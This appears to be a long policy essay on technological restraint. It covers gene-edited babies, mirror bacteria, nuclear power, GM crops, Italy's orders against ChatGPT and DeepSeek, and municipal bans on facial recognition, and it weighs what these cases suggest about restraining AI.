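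This case is partly good evidence that people will inevitably use a technology once they know how. The knowledge was widespread, and one determined man went ahead even though nearly everyone in the field disapproved and Chinese guidelines already forbade it. But other scientists denounced him instead of competing with him, and by the autumn of 2026 nobody else had credibly claimed to have made an edited baby.

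*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant laws, guidelines or other policy documents in 96. The survey found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's summary, *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*.

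The rules on laboratory research, where scientists edit embryos but don't start a pregnancy, were much looser. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 countries prohibited such research, 11 permitted it, 56 had no policy and six had unclear policies. Most countries therefore restricted the use of the technique while leaving scientists free to improve it.

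The survey covers governments' written policies and does not measure whether people obey them. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier re*, explain that they sorted countries by the text of their policies and did not examine the national context or predict what courts and legislatures might do later. The count of 75 also leaves 31 countries without a prohibition, and a company needs only one of them to work in.

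Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Preventive has raised almost $30 million, and KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* says that its backers reportedly include Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband.

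The start-ups present their work as a way to prevent disease. Tie told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people have inherited conditions such as Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis. Her company tests its editing tools on cells from embryos donated by affected families. But when about 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss new ways of having children, Undark found clear interest in engineering people to be smarter and stronger.

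Gene editing is also improving. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported that it had changed single letters of DNA in early embryos without detecting the chromosome damage that older methods can cause. Hurt (2026) notes in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* that the researchers themselves called clinical use premature. She also quotes Ellen Wright Clayton, a professor of law and health policy, who worries that only rich people could afford such treatments.

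The start-ups have challenged the norm but haven't broken it so far. NPR reports that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States and that Origin's work is at an early stage. Tie is trying to persuade the public to reconsider, and Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says his company will first find out whether editing can be safe. People would have little reason to argue publicly against a rule they didn't care about.

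But the American rule is fragile. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical treatments, from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew this measure every year, and a well-funded industry could lobby against it. The start-ups also have private investors, so they do not rely on the public funders that restrained Berg's generation.

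### Mirror bacteria

A much newer attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Some respected scientists wanted to build a mirror cell. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, say they began working towards one in about 2018. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for such work in 2019. The scientists were curious and had some hope of practical uses, such as making long-lasting drugs.

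In December 2024 both of them joined 36 other scientists in asking everyone to stop. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it. They could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of the world's species. Most had been sceptical of the danger before they studied it.

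They also considered whether scientists could make a mirror bacterium safely, for instance by designing it to die outside the laboratory. They concluded that such safeguards could fail and that, once one mirror bacterium existed, somebody could fairly easily make another without the safeguards. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem, because users can remove their safeguards. They proposed preventing the first mirror bacterium from being made. They thought there was time to do this, because making one was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

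The evidence is indirect because scientists could confirm some of the predictions only by making the organism, which is what they want to avoid. Asimov Press notes that the technical report behind the warning uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. Faced with Collingridge's dilemma, the scientists are trying to control a technology while that is still easy, and they accept that they may be wrong about its effects.

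Several institutions have since taken up the warning. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, said that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, reports that a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has called for a global moratorium.

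The United States went further in July, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. This is part of a wider ban on research that makes germs more dangerous. Universities that receive federal money must also report any such work they do with other money, and a scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

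The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts fear the wider ban, which was due to take effect in mid-November, will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Mirror molecules on their own are useful, and according to The Straits Times, more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue, along with most work on artificial cells, but some of the same techniques would help someone build a mirror bacterium. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established method for deciding which research to restrict. The question may become urgent sooner than expected,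 because in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a non-mirror artificial cell that could grow and divide for a few generations.

Mirror bacteria are therefore a good example of people choosing to hold back before they have the capability. They offer little evidence about whether that choice will last, because no laboratory has yet had to turn down a project that it could finish.

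### Which conditions AI shares

Supporters of limits on AI sometimes cite this history. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) lists human cloning and heritable editing among the technologies that humanity has chosen not to pursue, and proposes that it likewise choose not to build AI more capable than human experts. The strength of these precedents depends on why the biologists' restraint worked and whether the same causes are present in AI.

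Restraint was easier because the profession was small. Leading molecular biologists in 1974 knew each other, met at the same conferences and published in the same journals. They also worked mainly for recognition, which a scientist can't get from a secret experiment. He Jiankui announced the gene-edited twins because he wanted credit, and the announcement led to his punishment.

Few organisations work at the frontier of AI, so here too only a small group would need to agree to stop. But these organisations are commercial rivals, and they can make money from a system without telling other researchers how it works. Below the frontier, far too many people can build AI systems for personal ties to restrain them. After Connor Leahy decided not to release his replica of GPT-2, two students who had no obligation to him released theirs.

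Biologists also depended on institutions that could refuse them. NIH could withdraw a grant, and a doctor who implanted an edited embryo could lose their licence. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, and in most countries they don't need a licence to train a model, so a research council that refused to fund dangerous AI would have little effect. Control over the supply of advanced chips, which developers can't do without, is probably the nearest equivalent to NIH's power.

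Commercial demand is another reason AI may be harder to restrain than genetic engineering. Few people want to buy a clone or a mirror bacterium, whereas AI already has a mass market. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model and spend the proceeds on the next. Maas thinks the features that made restraint easier are weaker or missing in AI, but he warns against concluding that restraint is impossible.

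Moral agreement is the hardest condition to judge. Most people disliked human cloning as soon as they heard about it, and few stood to lose from a ban. Aguirre cites polls in which a strong majority opposed building machines smarter than people, but he admits that this position is rare among AI developers and in policy debates. In 1974 the leading genetic engineers called for the halt and observed it. Some prominent AI researchers signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but the companies able to train the largest models did not stop. People also disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, whereas almost everybody accepted that a botched experiment on an embryo would harm a child.

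AI therefore shares only part of one condition, the small number of leading developers. It is much more like recombinant DNA than cloning, because it is useful, profitable and attractive to the people who would have to give it up. With recombinant DNA, a short halt was followed by rules that matched the danger, but Aguirre is asking for a much longer halt.

### Whether anyone gave up much

A determinist can accept this history and still say that the biologists gave up very little, as Barnett and colleagues do about cloning. The argument applies to the other cases too. Adamala and colleagues themselves describe the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria as limited and say that chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one, which removes much of the need for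 editing.

Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments even though many of them expected the technology to be valuable, Stanford was seeking a patent, and rivals in several countries could have used the moratorium to get ahead. This shows that people can interrupt even a very promising technology, but the pause lasted seven months and the scientists expected to resume.

Another reply, from Maas, is that once people abandon a technology, later observers assume it would never have worked, even if many people at the time thought it was inevitable. He gives the example of mechanical sawmills, which would have been profitable in England but went unbuilt for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Still, Maas accepts that in some of his cases people dropped a technology because they thought it was unworkable or too expensive, and it is often hard to tell which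 motive was decisive.

A ban can also keep demand low. Nobody knows how many parents would pay for an edited embryo, because most countries that have considered the matter forbid clinics to offer one. Investment in the start-ups suggests that the number isn't small. If the bans survive the start-ups' lobbying, they will be better evidence of restraint than they were when hardly anyone wanted to break them.

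The objection still succeeds against the strongest use of these precedents, because in none of the three cases did people permanently give up something with large and proven benefits. In each case, they could also get most of what they wanted in a safer way. Aguirre similarly claims that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI systems below the limit he proposes. If he is right, the loss from holding back would be closer to the loss from forgoing mirror bacteria than to the loss from forgoing insulin. His claim is difficult to check because nobody can measure the benefits of systems that don't yet exist.

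## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where countries with the same knowledge chose differently

The biologists who held back from cloning babies and making mirror bacteria gave up little of proven value. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are a harder test of whether societies can choose, because both work, both have made money, and rich countries have had access to both for decades. Similar countries still use them to very different degrees, so shared knowledge and a valuable product are not enough to determine how widely a country uses a technology. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany and Italy produce no nuclear power. American farmers plant modified seed in most of their maize fields, and European farmers plant hardly any.

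### Three countries and the same reactors

*Same events, different trajectories* (Dei, Locatelli and colleagues) compares the nuclear histories of France, Germany, Italy and Britain, all of which built reactors early. When oil prices soared in 1973, France and Italy were about equally dependent on oil, at 69 and 75 percent. France responded by building a huge number of reactors. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), its government announced the programme without public or parliamentary debate. The state owned the utility, EDF, and guaranteed its loans, and EDF saved money by reusing standard designs.

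Italy's governments deliberated and built little, so nuclear power never supplied more than about 5 percent of the country's electricity. In November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three questions about it. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* explains that these concerned the procedure for choosing sites, payments to local councils and the national utility's projects abroad, not whether to close the plants. Between 72 and 81 percent voted to repeal the existing rules, and later governments completed the exit from nuclear power. L'Unione Sarda's *La nuova vita del nucleare dopo quarant’anni di esilio* records that three of the four plants had already stopped before the vote, one in 1978 and two in the autumn of 1986. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but in June 2011, three months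 after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan.

Germany had relied much more on nuclear power, which once supplied up to 30 percent of its electricity. Protests against a planned plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and limited the lifetimes of old ones. Angela Merkel's government extended those lifetimes in 2010, but after Fukushima it decided to close all reactors by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, slightly late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

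Every country saw the same accident in Japan, yet France kept its reactors. Dei and colleagues attribute the difference to "momentum", the resistance to change that builds up when companies, workers, regulators and customers all depend on a technology. France had a lot of it, the 2002 law had already weakened Germany's, and Italy never built up much. This explanation is plausible, but the study lists 21 factors for only four countries, so it can't show which were decisive.

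They also describe themselves as engineers with long experience in the nuclear sector, and they tend to attribute the German and Italian decisions to fear and hostile media. Their evidence also supports a less flattering view of France, where, by their own account, officials shut dissenting voices out of the decision. Citizens had the most say in the countries that rejected nuclear power, while a small group of officials and engineers made the choice in France.

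### How long a refusal lasts

In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that allows a return to nuclear power. Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law does not authorise any reactor and that Italy still has no permanent store for its old radioactive waste. The government has twelve months to write the detailed rules. Its target for producing nuclear electricity is 2034, according to Limoncelli's *Ritorno al nucleare* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026) cites the national energy plan's estimate that reactors could meet 11 to 22 percent of demand by 2050.

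Opponents of Italy's plan to restart nuclear power want another referendum. Grandi (2026), in *Nucleare*, argues that parliament has no political right to overrule two popular votes. The legal position is less clear. Italy's Constitutional Court held in 2012 that parliament may not simply restore a law that voters have repealed, but Giornale di Brescia points out that parliament may legislate on the same subject again. Public opinion has also shifted. The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power* cites a June poll in which 51 percent supported a restart, though a majority opposed a plant near their homes.

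Germany is debating its nuclear exit but has not reversed it. The far-right party AfD proposed a restart in March 2026, as CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026) reports. In June, a group of former plant managers said a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a strategic mistake, but Newstream's *Jádro je mrtvé, ať žije jaderná fúze* says the parties have not agreed to restart even a few reactors. The chance of new reactors being built is still minimal, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Vrací se Němci k jádru?*.

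Italy has refused nuclear power for almost forty years, and the country will go without it for years to come even if parliament's reversal stands. The choice has lasted a long time, but it is far from permanent.

### Modified crops on two continents

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. They now grow them on more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soybean and cotton land, mostly varieties that survive a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. Farmers in the European Union may grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. They plant it mainly in Spain, on less than 1 percent of the EU's maize land. Europe had the knowledge to do more, since scientists in the Belgian city of Ghent were among the first to put foreign genes into plants.

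American regulators mostly apply existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests to modified crops, while the EU requires special authorisation because of how the plant was made. A developer submits its evidence to the European Food Safety Authority, and the European Commission then proposes a decision to the member states. The member states often fail to reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission has to decide. Since 2015 a government has also been able to stop an approved crop from being grown in its country for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and more than half of the member states soon did so.

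Europeans have mostly declined to grow genetically modified crops or knowingly eat them, but they still depend on farmers abroad who grow them. Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya every year to feed its livestock, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. They do have to label food that itself contains more than 0.9 percent of an approved modified ingredient, and most supermarkets avoid selling such food.

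Gene editing has reopened the question of how strictly to regulate modified crops, because it can alter a plant without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fall under the strict rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants would need no special risk assessment, and only the seed would carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would stay under the old rules. Formal approval was due in 2026, followed by a transition of about two years. England began applying its own lighter rules in November 2025.

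The United States, by contrast, tightened its regulation of gene-edited plants for a time. In December 2024 a federal judge struck down a 2020 rule that had exempted many of them from review, and the Department of Agriculture returned to its older procedures. A country that has embraced a technology can still change the rules for its use.

### How countries refuse without a ban

Reactor construction in the United States halted without any American government ever deciding to stop it. AI Impacts attributes the halt mainly to safety rules that grew stricter and often changed while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulation was probably not the only cause, because in the same decade interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

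Reactors are a risky investment because the owner spends most of the money before selling any electricity, and every year of delay adds interest. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) adds that American electricity markets do not pay properly for reliability and that utilities avoid risk. Even in France, EDF connected its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, to the grid twelve years late and at about four times the original budget. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that France still plans at least six more large reactors. Private owners are less able to absorb such losses. Dei and colleagues note that rescuing British Energy, a privatised nuclear company, after its 2002 financial crisis cost British taxpayers more than £10 billion.

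Liability laws can encourage a technology or discourage it. The United States has limited what a reactor's owner must pay after an accident since 1957, because investors would not otherwise have taken the risk. Germany discouraged modified crops by making farmers who grow them pay if pollen from the crops contaminates a neighbour's harvest, even when the farmers have followed every rule.

Buyers in one country can also stop a technology from being adopted in another. Monsanto, a seed company, shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat in 2004 because North American farmers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would reject their grain. Two years later, traces of an unapproved modified rice turned up in American supplies and exports suffered. Its developer, Bayer, eventually agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. With wheat, reluctant customers abroad held back the country that was keenest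 on modified crops, whereas determinists expect the countries that adopt a technology to pull the others along.

Early choices become hard to undo. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that each doubling of nuclear capacity at first reduced the cost of building more. Costs rose from about 1970. Because of regulation and protest, companies built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further orders. A country that leaves the industry also loses its suppliers and trained staff. Even Britain, which never left, is already short of nuclear workers because so many are close to retirement.

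A decision to accept a technology also becomes hard to reverse. France would have to replace most of its power supply to give up nuclear power as Germany did, and American grain merchants would have to separate the modified and conventional harvests that they now mix. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, except that refusing a technology becomes hard to reverse as well as using it.

### AI Impacts and the technologies that people resisted

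The nuclear case study is part of the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* run by AI Impacts, a research group. The project collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. AI Impacts hopes to learn from them how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development. The group has investigated three cases.

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Nobody has done it, and opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments. Critics say nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition also prevents research that could test its safety.

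In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that 100,000 to a million people died because the trials weren't used, though Korzekwa's own summary gives only "many thousands". No legislature had decided to accept those deaths. Review boards decide whether a trial is ethical, and people blame them when an approved trial goes wrong but rarely when a useful one doesn't take place.

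In all three cases, restraint usually came from many small decisions. Local protesters blocked one plant and then joined a national movement, a regulator added another requirement, or a review board chose the cautious option. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. But norms can weaken quickly. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with particles in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

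Korzekwa mainly doubts that the people who could have built these technologies were strongly tempted to. Cleaner air from nuclear power would benefit millions of people, but the company that built the reactor couldn't charge them for it. An investor who turned down a project that would have lost money wasn't resisting much temptation. AI companies can charge for most of what they offer, so the temptation to build AI is probably stronger.

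The cases also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint and then picked promising ones, much as Ogburn and Thomas listed only inventions that somebody had made. Three good examples are enough to refute the claim that people always pursue a valuable technology. To estimate how likely people are to hold back, a researcher would need a list of tempting technologies chosen regardless of what happened to them, including those that people tried and failed to restrain.

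Arguments from analogy have a similar weakness, because an author can choose the comparison that suits the conclusion. Hatz (2025), a review of historical analogies for AI, mentions comparisons with fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission. Comparing France, Germany and Italy provides better evidence than a list of refusals because it includes France, which adopted nuclear power.

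### What refusal has cost

AI Impacts cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of Germany's closure of about half of its nuclear plants. Other power stations, many of them coal-fired, made up the shortfall. The closures added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The avoided waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

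AI Impacts makes a rougher calculation for the United States, in which cheap reactors replace a fifth of the country's electricity supply, or 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including accidents. Replacing coal would therefore prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, and replacing gas about 2,400. The lower figure is more realistic today because gas has already displaced much of America's coal. The calculation also assumes that better regulation would have made reactors cheap, which nobody can prove.

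The most famous example among modified crops is Golden Rice, whose inventors announced in 2000 that they had made rice that produces a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had caused the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone over about a decade.

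That estimate assumes farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002. But the first version contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders struggled for years to produce a variety that yielded well. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development scholar Dominic Glover argue that these difficulties delayed the rice more than activists did. Opponents and regulators are probably responsible for only part of the loss, but even a small part would be a great deal of suffering.

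People who want to restrict AI often cite nuclear power to show that societies can stop a technology, but it also shows that they can stop one they would have done better to keep. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book about the danger of superintelligence, argues that the United States has regulated housing, medicine and nuclear power far too heavily, and that it would be absurd to restrict them but not a machine that could kill everyone.

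That argument is consistent, but it depends on regulators judging AI better than they judged reactors, and the nuclear record gives reason to doubt that they will. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to close nuclear plants, and the plants that replaced them killed about a thousand people a year. The accident was shown on television, but nobody could tell which cases of lung disease the closures had caused. A single alarming AI incident might similarly lead to a ban on something useful while a less visible danger stays unregulated.

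A country can reasonably refuse a technology even when the statistics favor using it. Some Germans objected to leaving dangerous waste to later generations, and an average accident risk doesn't capture how people feel about a rare disaster that could empty a region. Voters are entitled to make sacrifices to avoid such outcomes. But Germany could have closed its coal plants first, and most of the people who died from the extra pollution did not know that the nuclear closures put them at risk.

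### Whether a country could afford to refuse AI

Giving up nuclear power has cost Germany money and made its air dirtier, but it is unlikely to lead a neighbour to conquer the country. A country that gives up AI may fall behind in weapons, intelligence and productivity at once, and would then face the selection pressure that Dafoe describes. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, warns that the United States could fall behind its rivals even without deliberately giving up AI, if a large AI disaster destroyed public trust as Chernobyl did.

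The contrast is real, though energy is a strategic matter too. France built its reactors partly to be independent of foreign suppliers, and Germany closed its last ones during the war in Ukraine, which had cut off most of its Russian gas. Germany and Italy could give up nuclear power because they had allies and could buy what they no longer produced. Italy is one of Europe's largest buyers of electricity from foreign nuclear plants, and European farmers buy genetically modified soya that they would not be allowed to grow.

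Most countries are already in a similar position with AI, since they use American or Chinese frontier models rather than train their own. Refusing to build such models would change little for them, and they could still ban particular uses at home. But they depend on sellers who may cut them off, and few armies would want to rely on a rival's model. The objection is strongest for the United States and China, which would give up a lead.

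The two countries would also gain less from refusing AI alone. Korzekwa points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. Germany removed most of the danger on its own soil by closing its plants. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a country that refused to build it would lose the benefits and still face the danger from whoever built it.

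## Bans on AI already in use: ChatGPT in Italy and facial recognition

No country has tried to give up AI altogether, but some governments have banned a particular AI product or use after people had begun to rely on it. These bans are a hard test of the claim that society can still choose, because developers had already built the technology and the public already had it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

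On 20 March 2023 OpenAI suffered a data breach that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported.

The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a company use personal data only if it has one of a few listed legal grounds. It objected that OpenAI had no such ground for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision that restates the reasons, adds that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for people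 over 13.

The order concerned data and did not forbid Italians from using a chatbot. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he believed OpenAI was following the privacy laws (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

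Very few people made this decision. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an emergency rule, and the authority's four-member board ratified it on 8 April. By then the board had already met OpenAI's executives by video. On 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month:

- publish an explanation of how it used people's data to train its models, and show it to Italian users before they signed up
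- let people object to this use, including people who had never used ChatGPT
- let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their chats, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest"
- ask Italian users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

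It also demanded a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, with later deadlines.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). It had put up an information page for users and non-users (Lewis Silkin, *At the speed of AI*, 2023). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI also gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, so people in countries without a ban benefited too. But the conditions were modest. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw the model it had built from the disputed data, and a child could pass the age check by lying.

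The Garante had less success in punishing OpenAI. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the Garante and had not identified a legal ground before it began training. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the decision.

The court's reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court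 disagreed because, under European guidance, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already made a final decision, and the Garante had not.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, but its ruling cancelled the main European penalty against a chatbot maker. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarises the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Italy changed OpenAI's behaviour in a month by threatening its access to customers, while three years of formal proceedings had no lasting result. Italy would also find that threat harder to repeat against a company with an Irish office, although the court noted that national authorities can still take temporary measures in an emergency.

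### What programmers did without ChatGPT

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to estimate its effect on programmers. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how Italian users' activity changed after the ban and subtracted the change among users in Austria and France over the same days. The difference is the effect of the ban if activity in the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

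They found that Italian programmers became about 50 percent less likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program) in the first two working days of the ban. On an average day only 2.4 percent of the programmers in the sample published one, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and releases returned to normal from the third working day.

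Italians looked for ways around the block. The simplest is a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above their expected level on a 100-point index. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9 percent higher than expected over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had probably lost a couple of days finding a way to regain access.

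The economists' later work gives little support to the 50 percent figure, which people still quote. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced their first paper, covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. It found no significant effect on output overall. But Italian users' chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or a task on a project's list) on a given day fell by roughly a third, from about 1.4 percent.

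Less experienced programmers seem to have briefly done better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days after the ban, they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise, though they admit the tool may just have distracted them. The benefit shrank within days, perhaps because people found ways to use ChatGPT again.

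These results cover only four working days of the ban and only public code. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also kept working in Italy. AI systems have become far better at programming since then, and many more people depend on them, so a similar ban today would probably do much more harm. Still, the study shows that people got around a country's first attempt to cut off a popular AI service almost at once, and that the ban did little measurable damage in its first week.

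How much it mattered that people could get around the ban depends on the ban's purpose. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data, and OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back, so the order could work even while some Italians evaded it. If the Garante had wanted to keep people away from chatbots, anyone with a VPN could have thwarted it. Even then the ban would have had some effect, because many companies do not allow VPNs or Tor on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out.

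### DeepSeek and the copies that stayed

Italy tried again in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world. According to the Garante (2026), people downloaded the service millions of times within days. The two Chinese companies behind it told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then limited their processing of Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

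OpenAI had negotiated because it stood to lose a lot of business in Europe. DeepSeek had less reason to negotiate, and it had also published the weights of R1, the model behind the excitement. The order covered the companies' handling of data, but not the weights. Italians could still download R1, run one of its smaller versions on a home computer or use it through another company's servers, and the Garante could not have recalled the weights.

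This outcome was good for privacy, because a person who runs the model at home sends no conversations to China, but it would have been bad for a regulator who feared what the model itself could do. A national order can restrict a service that depends on a company's servers and an app store, but once the weights are public, an order has to target what people do with them.

### Facial recognition in American cities

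Some American cities have taken that approach with facial recognition, software that compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. They forbade their own employees to use it but did not try to stop everyone else from using it, even within the city.

In May 2019 San Francisco, the home of much of the technology industry, became the first large city to ban its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Its elected supervisors passed the ban by 8 votes to 1. Supporters feared that the technology would let the authorities follow anyone through public places, and that its mistakes would mainly affect people with dark skin. Later that year the US government's standards institute tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Black or Asian than if they were white.

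The ban did not apply to private companies, residents or federal agencies. But it covered city employees' iPhones, which unlocked by recognising their owner's face, and its drafters had not intended that. The supervisors amended the law within months so that departments could keep such devices.

Oakland and Berkeley in California soon passed bans of their own, followed by Boston, Minneapolis and more than a dozen other places. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, went furthest by also forbidding private businesses to use facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels.

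Not all these decisions lasted. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but when violent crime rose, the council voted in July 2022 to allow it for investigating serious offences. Virginia barred most local police from using the technology in 2021, but a new law a year later allowed its use under certain conditions. In both places, people who had feared surveillance either became more worried about crime or were outvoted by people who were.

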